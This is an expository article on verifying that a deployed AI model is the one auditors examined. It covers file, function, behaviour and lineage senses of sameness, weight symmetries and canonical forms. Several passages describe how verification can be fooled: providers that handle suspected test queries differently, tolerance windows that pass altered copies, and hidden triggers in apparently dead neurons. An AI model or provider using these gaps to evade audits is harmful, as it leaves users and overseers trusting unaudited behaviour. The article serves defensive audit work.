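# Verifying that a deployed AI model is the model that was audited

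## Four senses in which a deployed model can be the audited one

An audit of an AI model is an examination by someone outside the company that runs it. An auditor might measure how often the model helps with dangerous requests, or whether it treats male and female job applicants alike, and then publish the findings. The public doesn't use the auditor's copy of the model. People send their requests to a provider, the company that runs the model, though it may not have developed it. The findings are useful to them only if the deployed model, meaning whatever produces their answers, is the same as the audited model, meaning the exact weights and settings that the auditor examined. "The same" has at least four meanings here, and an auditor who checks the wrong one will either accuse honest companies or miss the changes that matter.

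Providers have commercial reasons to deploy a model that differs from the audited one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a smaller or compressed model costs less to run, and that a company under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant has spare capacity. The name of a service is poor evidence of whether the model has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route that the study used. The fourth was still offered under the same identifier, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly, with its preference for founders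 from elite universities shrinking by about a fifth. Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change that customers may see no sign of: version drift, where the provider changes how it serves a model, and product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind the name.

The question in this form goes back to at least 2023, when Bluemke, Collins and colleagues discussed it in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They treated it as an instance of "the edit problem", in which whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. They imagined users asking whether a system's predictions were "actually coming from the original audited model", and suggested a trusted registry of models and audits, with cryptographic evidence linking each prediction to a registry entry.

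### What a provider can change

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. The procedure runs in layers, each of which combines the previous layer's output with its own weights and passes on the result. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, carry much more information than the chosen token because they show how likely the other tokens were.

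Providers can alter a deployed model's behavior in several ways. Quantization means storing or computing with fewer bits per number, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its outputs. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can shift one trait, such as how readily the model refuses requests, while barely changing most others. A hidden system prompt is text that the provider places before the user's request without showing it to the user. It can change any answer without changing the model's weights.

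Two tools from cryptography help to specify such things exactly. A cryptographic hash is a short digest of a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same digest. A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so the data's owner cannot later swap it unnoticed. A provider that wants to keep its weights secret can publish a commitment to them instead.

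### File, function, behaviour, lineage

In the strictest sense, the deployed model is the same file as the audited one, bit for bit. The auditor hashes the weights it examined, and the provider loads a file with the same hash. A matching hash shows which weights the provider loaded, but the computation can still vary slightly. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a model of 4 billion weights identical to the byte and had it sort people's records in tasks such as income prediction and mortgage lending. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, three different processors reproduced all 204,204 decisions of a higher-precision reference. With a faster setting that rounds numbers before multiplying them, 41 decisions flipped on one processor and 39 on another, and the two sets of people affected overlapped only in part. These were tiny shares of the decisions, and no verdict of the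 main fairness tests changed.

Two models have the same function if, in ideal arithmetic, they give the same probabilities for every possible input. If $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, this means $f_\theta(x) = f_{\theta'}(x)$ for all $x$. Two models with the same function can still have different files. For example, reordering the neurons inside a layer and rearranging the connecting weights to match changes the file but not the function, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A change of weights that preserves the function is called a symmetry of the network.

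A looser sense is same behaviour within a tolerance, meaning that the outputs differ by no more than a stated amount on a stated kind of input. Cai and colleagues start from the exact version. If $P_{spec}(y|x)$ is the probability that the advertised model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ is the probability for the live service, the auditor tests whether the two are equal for prompts from a chosen distribution. Exact equality is too strict for real services. Cai and colleagues ran two small open models on their own machines, always taking the most probable token, and across 100 prompts the outputs never exactly matched those of commercial services offering the same models, which they attribute to differences in hardware and software. Practical checks therefore need a tolerance, but passing such a check doesn't show that the two models compute the same function. A quantized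 copy may pass although nearly all its probabilities have moved slightly, and so may a model with a large change confined to inputs that nobody tried. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) adds that a provider can configure two distinct models to produce similar outputs by intervening while they run.

Finally, two models share a lineage if one descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor, through further training, compression, merging or copying. Models with a shared lineage can behave differently, because a model may be fine-tuned specifically to change its behaviour. Similar behaviour also does not establish a shared lineage, since unrelated models from different companies can agree within a loose tolerance on an easy test.

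How closely a deployed model must match the audited one depends on the audit finding. Suppose an auditor reports that a model's selection rates for men and women differ by 0.03, against a limit of 0.05. Similar behaviour is then enough for the deployed model to pass too, provided that someone compares the two models on this difference in selection rates and sets the tolerance below 0.02, the audited model's margin. A general similarity score is not enough, because the deployed model can match the audited one on thousands of ordinary questions and differ on the few hundred that the audit was about.

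A finding that something is absent requires a stricter sense of sameness. If an auditor concludes from the weights that a model has no secret trigger for harmful behaviour, the conclusion carries over only to a deployed model that computes the same function, because the trigger could be an input that no test will include. Shared lineage supports findings about origin, such as whose model this one descends from and under what licence, but hardly any about behaviour. The same file is enough for all of these findings if it runs with the same settings and close enough to the same arithmetic, but findings about behaviour never strictly require the same file.

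### Five test cases

One useful way to judge a verification method is by which of the following it can distinguish from the audited model and from each other.

- Case A: the same network with its neurons reordered.
- Case B: a quantized copy.
- Case C: a copy that someone has fine-tuned to refuse less.
- Case D: another model that answers some of the requests, while the audited model answers the rest.
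- Case E: the same weights under a different hidden prompt.

| Case | Same file | Same function | Same behaviour within a tolerance | Same lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | No | Usually close; depends on the property | Yes |
| C | No | No | Not on the requests it should refuse | Yes |
| D | For some requests | For some requests | Depends on the share and the substitute | Not necessarily |
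| E | Yes | Yes for the network, no for the whole service | Depends on the prompt | Yes |

An auditor should accept A, because the provider has changed nothing of substance and rejecting A would be a false alarm. Accepting C would miss a serious change, because a safety audit is likely to have relied on the model's refusals.

Case D also calls for rejection, even if the other model handles only a small share of traffic. Cai and colleagues describe such a service as a blend of two models. If a share $q$ of the requests goes to the substitute, and $P_{sub}$ gives the substitute's probabilities, then

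$$P_{actual}(y|x) = (1-q)\,P_{spec}(y|x) + q\,P_{sub}(y|x).$$

As $q$ approaches 0, the blend becomes statistically hard to distinguish from the audited model, yet each affected user still gets an answer entirely from an unaudited one. The exception is a service whose declared design routes requests among several models, if the auditor examined all of them and the routing rule.

Cases B and E can't be settled until somebody says what the audit covered. For B, Zhang and Chu compared a strict 32-bit reference of a second open model, with 24 billion weights, with a common way of serving it at 8 bits. In an audit of employment-status predictions, the 8-bit version selected 54% of people where the reference selected 45%, and the gap between the sexes in selection rates fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417. The limit was 0.05, so the 8-bit version passed an audit that the reference failed. This evidence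 is weaker than it may appear, because the sampling uncertainty around both results includes the limit, the serving software changed along with the precision, and only two of 20 pass-or-fail verdicts on this model changed, both in this audit. Still, an auditor who had examined only one version could not have vouched for the other. If the audit covered the 8-bit version, the provider may serve it. If it covered only the full-precision weights, B needs new evidence on the properties that the audit measured.

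In case E, the weights stay fixed and their hash still matches, but the system prompt, filters, available tools or routing change, and risk changes with them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want each certificate to name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and to lapse when one of these changes materially. Settings do change, sometimes visibly. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) records a model whose context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, grew from 1,048,576 tokens in preview to 1,310,720 in production. A new prompt may be harmless if it makes a customer-service bot more polite, but it may invalidate the audit if it tells the model to answer everything. An auditor should accept E if the audit covered the new prompt or tested a rule that the prompt falls under.

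One might hope to handle B and E together by choosing a sensible tolerance and accepting whatever falls inside it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, tried this on coding agents, services in which a model reads, edits and runs code, and it failed badly. They ran an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, with different system prompts, for instance, or with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They also ran three altered copies: one quantized to 4 bits, one lightly edited, and one whose refusals somebody had removed. On a standardized scale, three of the honest configurations lay between 4.6 and 13.5 units from the default setting. The altered copies lay between 1.7 and 3.1. So a tolerance wide enough to pass every honest configuration caught none of the three copies. (Coding tasks give a model little occasion to refuse, which probably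 explains part of why the copy without refusals looked so innocent.)

A narrow tolerance, by contrast, can flag honest providers. When Lu and colleagues compared services with the default setting alone, their test raised a false alarm in 68.6% of audits of honest providers, against 1.4% when they compared each service with all nine permitted settings. They conclude that the list of permitted settings, which they call a deployment contract, has to be part of the claim under test. Whoever writes the list decides what it permits. Lu and colleagues allowed an official 8-bit release of the model but counted the official 4-bit release as a substitute, although both lower the model's numerical precision.

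### What the auditor can see, and whether the provider is trying to hide

An auditor can have roughly three levels of access to the deployed model. The highest is white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the weights in use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes the freedom to study the network's internal signals and to fine-tune it. The next is grey-box access, which gives the auditor log-probabilities, some internal activations (the numbers that pass between layers), or logs of the computation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that a number of existing checks depend on grey-box access or on a provider that honestly reports which model it ran. The lowest is black-box access, which gives the auditor only the model's answers. *From Transparency to Accountability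 and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit.

The boundary between the lower two is blurry because some providers give every customer a few log-probabilities, which they can later withdraw. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

What an auditor can check depends on which model it can access. It may hold a complete copy of the audited model, called a reference copy, but see only the deployed model's answers. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) faced this problem in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, where they designed a public trust that would license training data and check that developers used nothing else. A developer could pass the check with one model, then secretly train it further and deploy the result. They suggested that if the developer rents its computers,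 the company that owns the machines can check that a hash of the weights matches the audited model's before agreeing to run them. If the developer owns the machines but the trust has a reference copy, the trust can send secret inputs to the service and compare its log-probabilities with the copy's. If only the developer has the final weights, they thought the trust could do little.

Verification in all four senses is easier against a careless provider than against an adaptive one. A careless provider loads the wrong version, forgets to report an update or compresses the model to save money, but doesn't try to hide it. An adaptive provider knows the verification method and adjusts to it. Cai and colleagues consider providers that treat suspected test queries differently from ordinary traffic, and providers that stop releasing information that a check depends on. With such a provider, a good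 match on the auditor's queries may be no evidence that other users are getting the audited model.

Many audits do not try to rule this out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors verify that the models they examine are the ones in deployment, partly with statistical signatures, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Evidence that holds up against determined deception belongs to the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026.

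## How different weights can compute the same function

The following network has one input, two neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(4-x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The first neuron multiplies the input by 2 (its incoming weight), adds −1 (its bias), applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 3 (its outgoing weight). The second neuron has an incoming weight of −1, a bias of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1. At $x = 2$ the neurons contribute 9 and 2, so the output is 11.

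Suppose a provider swaps the two neurons, doubles the incoming weight and bias of the one that used to be first, and halves its outgoing weight:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4-x) + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$$

At $x = 2$ the contributions are now 2 and 9, so the output is still 11. The outputs agree for every other $x$ too, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$ is exactly twice $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$. But if the file lists incoming weights, then biases, then outgoing weights, it used to contain 2, −1, −1, 4, 3, 1 and now contains −1, 4, 4, −2, 1, 1.5. Every position holds a new number, so every hash of the file changes.

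The same two changes work in general. Take a layer that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU, applied to each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons and $D$ a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors, one for each neuron. The replacement

$$W_1 \to DPW_1,\qquad b_1 \to DPb_1,\qquad W_2 \to W_2P^{\top}D^{-1}$$

leaves the function exactly as it was. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, sets out which networks allow which changes. Reordering works whatever function the neurons apply, provided that all the neurons in the layer apply the same one. Rescaling needs a function like ReLU, for which doubling the input doubles the output. Networks built on the S-shaped tanh function allow a flip of sign instead.

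A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ possible orderings. For 4,096 neurons, an ordinary width, that is about $10^{13,019}$, and each neuron's scale factor can also vary continuously. Nobody could search through these one by one, but an auditor can often avoid the search by reducing both models to one standard form.

### Symmetries of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and each layer updates this vector twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

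The feed-forward network resembles the small example above, but many recent models use a more complicated design called SwiGLU. Each neuron computes two numbers from the same input, a "gate" value and an "up" value. It applies a smooth relative of ReLU to the gate value, multiplies the result by the up value, and sends the product through its "down" weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that a provider can multiply a neuron's up weights by any positive number and divide its down weights by the same number without changing the function. The gate weights have to stay the same, because the smooth function's output doesn't scale in proportion to its input. The provider can still reorder the neurons, as long as it reorders all three sets of weights in the same way.

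Attention allows much more. It runs in parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies the vector $x_m$ of the token at position $m$ by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to obtain a query, a key and a value. The score between the tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ is the query of one times the key of the other:

$$s_{mn} = (x_mW_Q)(x_nW_K)^{\top} = x_m\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,x_n^{\top}$$

A function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head averages the values according to these shares, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the average into an update to the hidden state.

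The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product, $W_QW_K^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QA$ and $W_K$ with $W_K(A^{-1})^{\top}$ leaves this product unchanged, because $A$ and its inverse cancel in $W_QAA^{-1}W_K^{\top}$. Similarly, for any invertible matrix $B$, replacing $W_V$ with $W_VB$ and $W_O$ with $B^{-1}W_O$ leaves $W_VW_O$ unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes both freedoms, as well as the reordering of whole heads, which has no effect because the layer adds up the heads' outputs. Since the matrix insertions don't change $W_QW_K^{\top}$ or $W_VW_O$, these products are a natural basis for fingerprints.

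If a head's queries and keys have $D$ coordinates, the matrix $A$ has $D^2$ numbers that the provider can choose almost freely. Morrow (2026) calculates in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that, in a basic transformer with $H$ heads of the usual size, this freedom makes a fraction $1/(2H)$ of the numbers in the attention matrices redundant, which is about 6% for a model with 8 heads.

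Softmax adds a small freedom of its own, since its outputs stay the same if all its inputs rise by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues point out that one can therefore add a fixed vector to every row of a matrix that feeds into a softmax. In a language model, the matrix that produces the final score of each possible next token is of this kind, and its rows can all shift together while every probability stays put. Morrow derives an odder consequence for basic attention. Some models add a constant vector, a bias, to every key, and this bias has no effect on the output whatsoever, so a provider could fill it with arbitrary numbers. (That no longer holds under the rotary position encoding described below, because the bias then contributes a different amount at each position.)

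In some transformers, the provider can also rotate the entire hidden state. The provider rotates the vectors that represent the tokens at the input, then adjusts every later matrix to accept rotated vectors and produce rotated updates. Normalization, which brings each vector to a standard size before the next matrix, can interfere with this. The common variant RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which stays the same under rotation. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which rotation changes. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the symmetry is strict only for models with RMSNorm, and that a LayerNorm model has to be rewritten first. RMSNorm also normally includes a learned multiplier for each coordinate, which an engineer has to merge into the following matrix before the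 rotation. Kim excludes symmetries that pass through normalization from the study's exact tests because they depend on such implementation details.

### How rotary encoding and grouped queries shrink the freedom

The score formula above takes no account of word order. Most current models supply it through rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then becomes

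$$s_{mn} = x_m\,W_Q\,R_{m-n}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_n^{\top},$$

where $R_{m-n}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. It now stands between $A$ and $A^{-1}$. They cancel only if $A$ commutes with the rotation, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference, and this has to hold for every distance at once.

The few matrices that satisfy this condition consist of one rotation and one positive scale factor for each pair of coordinates, according to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026). Each pair therefore has two free numbers, for a total of $D$ instead of $D^2$. A head with 128 coordinates has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. Sinusoidal encoding, an older method, adds a position-dependent vector to the input, which leaves all $D^2$ numbers free, as Tran and colleagues show. Neither method restricts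 the matrix between value and output, which can still be any invertible matrix.

Grouped-query attention also limits how the weights can change without changing the function. To save memory, several query heads share a single key head and a single value head. If the provider changes the shared key matrix, it must make the matching change in every query head of the group, so the heads can no longer vary independently. Morrow uses the example of Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads in 8 groups and 128 coordinates per head. Grouping alone reduces the free numbers between queries and keys from 1,048,576 to 131,072 per layer. Adding rotary encoding reduces them to $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$, by the same formula. Heads can trade places only within a group or when whole groups trade places, which reduces the number of permissible orderings of the 64 heads from about $10^{89}$ to about $10^{41}$.

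These reductions help anyone who has to work out which change a provider made. They don't make the file hash any more useful, because 1,024 free numbers are still enough to change almost every query and key weight in the layer.

### When the same function implies a known symmetry

Two models whose weights are related by a symmetry compute the same function. An auditor would also like to know whether two models must compute different functions if their weights still differ after every known symmetry is undone.

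For ReLU networks, under certain conditions, the two known symmetries, rescaling and reordering neurons, are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. The two-neuron example shows why. The graph of $f$ consists of straight pieces, with slope −1 up to $x = 1/2$, slope 5 from there to $x = 4$, and slope 6 beyond. The slope changes exactly where a neuron's input crosses zero. At $x = 1/2$ it jumps by 6, which is the product of that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, $2 \times 3$ before the rescaling and $4 \times 1.5$ after it. Someone who sees only the graph can recover the position and size of each jump, but not how the 6 splits into two factors or which neuron comes first in the file.

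In deeper networks the creases bend and overlap, and the theorems need more assumptions. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) reviews several of these theorems. One requires every neuron's crease to cross the creases of all the neurons in the layers directly before and after it. Another shows that every network design whose layers never widen between input and output has some weights with no generic equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling. Zhao and colleagues report a similar theorem for networks in which every layer is wider than the input. In their experiments, additional "hidden" symmetries became rarer as the input and the layers grew wider, and more common as the network grew deeper. Large models are both wide and deep, so it is hard to say how common hidden symmetries are in them.

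Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also prove that, under their condition, two networks of the same design that agree on just part of the input space must have equivalent weights, and so must agree everywhere else too. But the agreement has to be exact. They cite a proof that networks can nearly agree while having very different weights. For almost any design, there is a series of networks whose outputs shrink towards zero everywhere, while the weights needed to produce those outputs grow without limit. An auditor who finds that two models give nearly the same answers has therefore learned very little about whether their weights match.

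For attention, the converse is a recent result. Tran and colleagues restate an earlier paper's result for a single attention layer without position encoding, then extend it to rotary encoding. They subtract one layer from the other and treat the difference as one large layer that contains the heads of both. If the two layers compute the same function, this large layer outputs zero for every input. They prove that heads with different scoring rules cannot cancel one another out, so each head in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same scoring rule. The two layers therefore have the same number of heads, and one can be turned into the other by reordering its heads and applying the permitted matrix insertions.

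The theorem requires the four matrices of every head to have full rank, which means that none of the head's coordinates is redundant. The heads within a layer must also score tokens differently from each other, and with rotary encoding, no head's scoring matrix may be zero at any distance. Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions with probability 1. This suggests that honest models will meet them too, but an adaptive provider can deliberately choose weights that do not.

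A larger gap is that a language model has dozens of layers, and Tran and colleagues know of no work that characterizes the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. An auditor who finds a symmetry that turns the audited weights into the deployed ones has therefore shown that two complete language models compute the same function in ideal arithmetic, but failing to find one doesn't show that the functions differ.

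### Dead, duplicated and cancelling neurons

The simplest exceptions to the converse theorems involve dead neurons, which always output 0. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a neuron with an incoming weight of 0 is dead whether its bias is −1 or 0, yet no rescaling turns one version into the other. A dead neuron's outgoing weight can also be any number without changing the function.

Duplicate neurons are just as easy to construct. If the network from the start of this section gains a third neuron with the same incoming weight and bias as the first, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Outgoing weights of 1 and 2 therefore give the same function as 3 and 0, or 100 and −97. If the two outgoing weights are 5 and −5, the neurons cancel, and the provider can change their shared incoming weight and bias without changing the function. Similarly, when two attention heads score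 tokens identically, only the sum of their value–output products affects the result, so the provider can change both products as long as their sum stays the same.

Cancellation can also happen among neurons that all do useful work. For any numbers $x$ and $y$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y).$$

For instance, both sides equal 3 when $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. The three neurons on the left have different creases, none is dead or duplicated, and no reordering or positive rescaling turns them into the three on the right. The identity holds because the inputs of the three neurons add up to zero. Random weights would never meet this condition, but a person can easily choose weights that do.

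These differences in weights don't harm users, because the function is the same, but they make it harder for an auditor to recognize that it is the same. An honest provider whose compression software has merged some duplicate neurons might be falsely accused, and a company that copied someone else's model might find it easier to deny the copying.

A neuron that appears dead may output 0 on every input anyone has tried but become active on some other input. Zhao and colleagues call a change of weights a data-dependent symmetry if it preserves the outputs on a given set of inputs, but not necessarily on others. Changing the outgoing weights of an apparently dead neuron is one example. It preserves the output on every tested input, but it changes the function if some untested input activates the neuron, and such an input could serve as a hidden trigger.

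### Rounding makes the agreement approximate

All the equalities so far assume ideal arithmetic. Computers round after nearly every operation, and the rounding depends on the size of the numbers and the order in which the machine adds them. (The doubling and halving in the two-neuron example are harmless in this respect. Computers store numbers in binary, where multiplying by 2 costs no accuracy unless the result is too large or too small to store. Multiplying by 3 and dividing by 3 would be less clean.)

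Kim measured the effect on trained models by rescaling the matrices within attention heads by factors from 0.125 to 10. Kim used 32-bit arithmetic and switched off a faster mode of the kind that flipped decisions in Zhang and Chu's experiment. The tests compared logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. In 66 tests on small text classifiers, no logit changed by more than about 0.000015, and no prediction changed. The largest change in any model was 0.00645, in GPT-2-medium, and it didn't alter any predictions. Only one prediction flipped, a next-token prediction in one of 72 tests on GPT-2-large, or 0.0492% of the predictions in that test. The logits in those 72 tests never changed by more than 0.0001, but even a change that small can flip a prediction when two candidate tokens are almost tied.

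A single changed token can change the rest of a generated answer, so a word-for-word comparison would sometimes reject a provider that had only reordered or rescaled the weights. Lower numerical precision makes the differences larger.

### Why honest providers rewrite weights

Providers have good reasons to use these symmetries, most commonly to reduce the error from quantization. When software stores a group of numbers in 4 bits, it rounds them to an evenly spaced grid, and the largest number in the group sets the spacing. If the group is just 8 and 0.4, and the grid has seven steps between 0 and the largest number, each step is about 1.14, and 0.4 rounds to 0, an error of 0.4. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first turns it into roughly 5.94 and 5.37, which shrinks the steps to 0.85 and the total error to about 0.28. A rotation spreads an outlier over several coordinates, and the symmetry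 ensures that the rotation itself doesn't change the function the model computes.

Engineers have built several tools on this idea. Kim describes an early method that rescales adjacent layers to even out the range of their weights, and a later one, SmoothQuant, that shifts the scale of troublesome activations into the neighbouring weight matrix. SliceGPT rotates the hidden state before deleting rows and columns, and only the deletion changes the function. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) describes two more tools, QuaRot, which applies random rotations, and SpinQuant, which learns the best ones.

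Bento and Seabra's own method learns the rotations during a short additional training run. They compared it with a control model that had the same training but no rotations, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At 16 bits, the rotated and unrotated versions had the same perplexity to two decimal places, 9.56 for a small Qwen model and 4.08 for Llama-2 7B. With 4-bit weights, perplexity rose to 27.69 and 13.22 in the control models, but only to 16.76 and 5.45 in the rotated ones. The test used a single passage of 2,048 tokens, and in a harsher setting the rotations did not improve Llama-2's accuracy on reasoning tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, a gap this wide at 4 bits, with none at 16, is strong evidence that equivalent weights no longer compute the same function after quantization.

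This can mislead an auditor with a reference copy. If the auditor quantizes the copy in the standard way and compares it with the provider's 4-bit model, they might find large differences, even though the provider started from exactly the audited weights and arguably preserved their behaviour better. The software can also differ, because some rotations can't be merged entirely into the weights. Bento and Seabra's method can fully merge the rotation between value and output, but only half of the rotation in the SwiGLU network. The other half runs as an extra operation for every token, which added 3% to 5% to the time for that part of the model. The method doesn't use the link between query and key, because rotary encoding leaves too little freedom there to be worth the trouble.

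Pruning, which removes parts of a model that seem unimportant, is sensitive in the same way. Kim took two equivalent versions of a text classifier, ranked their attention heads by a common measure based on gradients (how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in each weight), and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each. The two lists differed in four heads. The versions made identical predictions before pruning, but afterwards one was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, close to guessing. Auditors with white-box access face the same problem, because their gradient-based rankings of a model's components can change when the provider has merely rescaled some matrices.

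Different weights or an unfamiliar rotation in the serving code are therefore not signs of cheating by themselves, although a provider could also choose among equivalent weights to embed a watermark. To avoid suspicion, a provider can record the reorderings, scale factors and rotations it applied. The auditor can then apply them to the reference copy, repeat the quantization with the same software and settings, and check whether the result matches the deployed file.

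## Reducing equivalent weights to one standard form

If a provider has no record of how it rewrote the weights, an auditor who has both files can convert each to a canonical form, a standard set of weights that represents all the sets equivalent under known symmetries. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, adds the requirement that a definite algorithm must produce this form from the weights. For a ReLU network, it can work as follows:

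1. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, compute the length of its vector of incoming weights, $\rho = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots}$
2. Divide the incoming weights and the bias by $\rho$, and multiply the outgoing weights by $\rho$.
3. Sort the neurons by a fixed rule, such as smallest bias first, and rearrange the next layer's weights to match.
4. Repeat for each later hidden layer. Don't rescale the output layer, because no later layer could compensate.
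5. Round every number to a fixed number of decimals, write the numbers in a fixed order and hash the result.

The table applies this to the two-neuron network $f$ from the previous section and its reordered, rescaled version $g$. Each triple gives a neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight.

| Stage | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 3), (−1, 4, 1) | (−1, 4, 1), (4, −2, 1.5) |
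| Scaled | (1, −0.5, 6), (−1, 4, 1) | (−1, 4, 1), (1, −0.5, 6) |
| Sorted by bias | (1, −0.5, 6), (−1, 4, 1) | (1, −0.5, 6), (−1, 4, 1) |

After rounding to four decimals, both networks give the same list: 1.0000, −1.0000, −0.5000, 4.0000, 6.0000, 1.0000. The hashes of the two lists therefore match, although the hashes of the original files differ. As Kutomanov points out, the scaled numbers also describe each neuron's crease, the boundary where the neuron switches on. The incoming weights give the crease's direction, and the size of the bias is the crease's distance from the origin. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero has no crease and needs a separate rule, because step 2 would divide by zero.

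### What a standard form of attention has to fix

In a transformer, a standard form has to fix the order of the attention heads and the basis inside each head, meaning the axes used for its queries, keys and values. The simplest approach is to replace each head's separate matrices with two products, query–key and value–output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats these products as the canonical representation of each head, and François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list them as the quantities that a change of basis leaves unchanged.

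Under rotary position encoding, two heads with the same plain query–key product score tokens the same way at distance zero but can score them differently at other distances. A verifier that hashes only the plain product could therefore accept a changed model.

For values and outputs, a standard tool of linear algebra can pick one pair of matrices out of all the equivalent ones. Singular value decomposition writes the product as

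$$W_VW_O = U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

where the columns of $U$ have length one and stand at right angles to each other, as do those of $V$, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values, in descending order. The auditor then replaces $W_V$ with $U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $W_O$ with $\Sigma^{1/2}V^{\top}$. Every equivalent version of the head has the same product, so it leads to the same pair. The rule also has to settle signs, because a column of $U$ and its partner in $V$ can flip together. It could require the largest entry in each column of $U$ to be positive. If two singular values are equal, their columns can rotate into each other and the decomposition no longer picks a single pair.

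Queries and keys under rotary encoding have less freedom, with only one rotation and one scale factor for each pair of coordinates. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) fixes the overall scale of paired matrices by balancing them until both have the same Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the query matrix has norm 8 and the key matrix norm 2, halving the first and doubling the second gives 4 and 4. Kim proves that exactly one balanced version exists, whatever the starting scale. An auditor could apply the same rule to each coordinate pair separately, then rotate the pair until a chosen row of the key matrix lies along the first axis. The auditor could also order the heads by their largest singular value, which doesn't depend on the basis.

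The coordinates of the hidden state must also be standardized, and first, because nearly every matrix in the model reads or writes them. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that a model with LayerNorm gives the same logits after any reordering of these coordinates, provided that all the matrices and the normalization's multipliers are adjusted to match. A model with RMSNorm also allows sign flips. Where merging the multipliers into the matrices allows any rotation, a singular value decomposition of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) could fix the axes.

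### Matching against a reference copy

An auditor with a reference copy can search for the reordering that brings the deployed weights closest to the reference, instead of using a sorting rule. For a single layer, this is an assignment problem. The auditor scores how well each neuron in one network matches each neuron in the other, then looks for the one-to-one pairing with the best total score. The Hungarian algorithm solves this exactly, in time that grows at most as the cube of the number of neurons.

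The layers interact, though, because reordering one layer rearranges the inputs of the next. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) describes how Git Re-Basin, a widely used alignment method, deals with this. It solves the assignment for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the network until the pairings stop changing. This process can settle on a good reordering that isn't the best one. A related method, TransFusion, also matches attention heads. Gupta and colleagues call the aligned weights canonical, but their order can depend on the chosen reference. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (Erdogan, 2025) combines the two approaches by aligning networks to a reference and scaling each neuron's incoming weights to length one.

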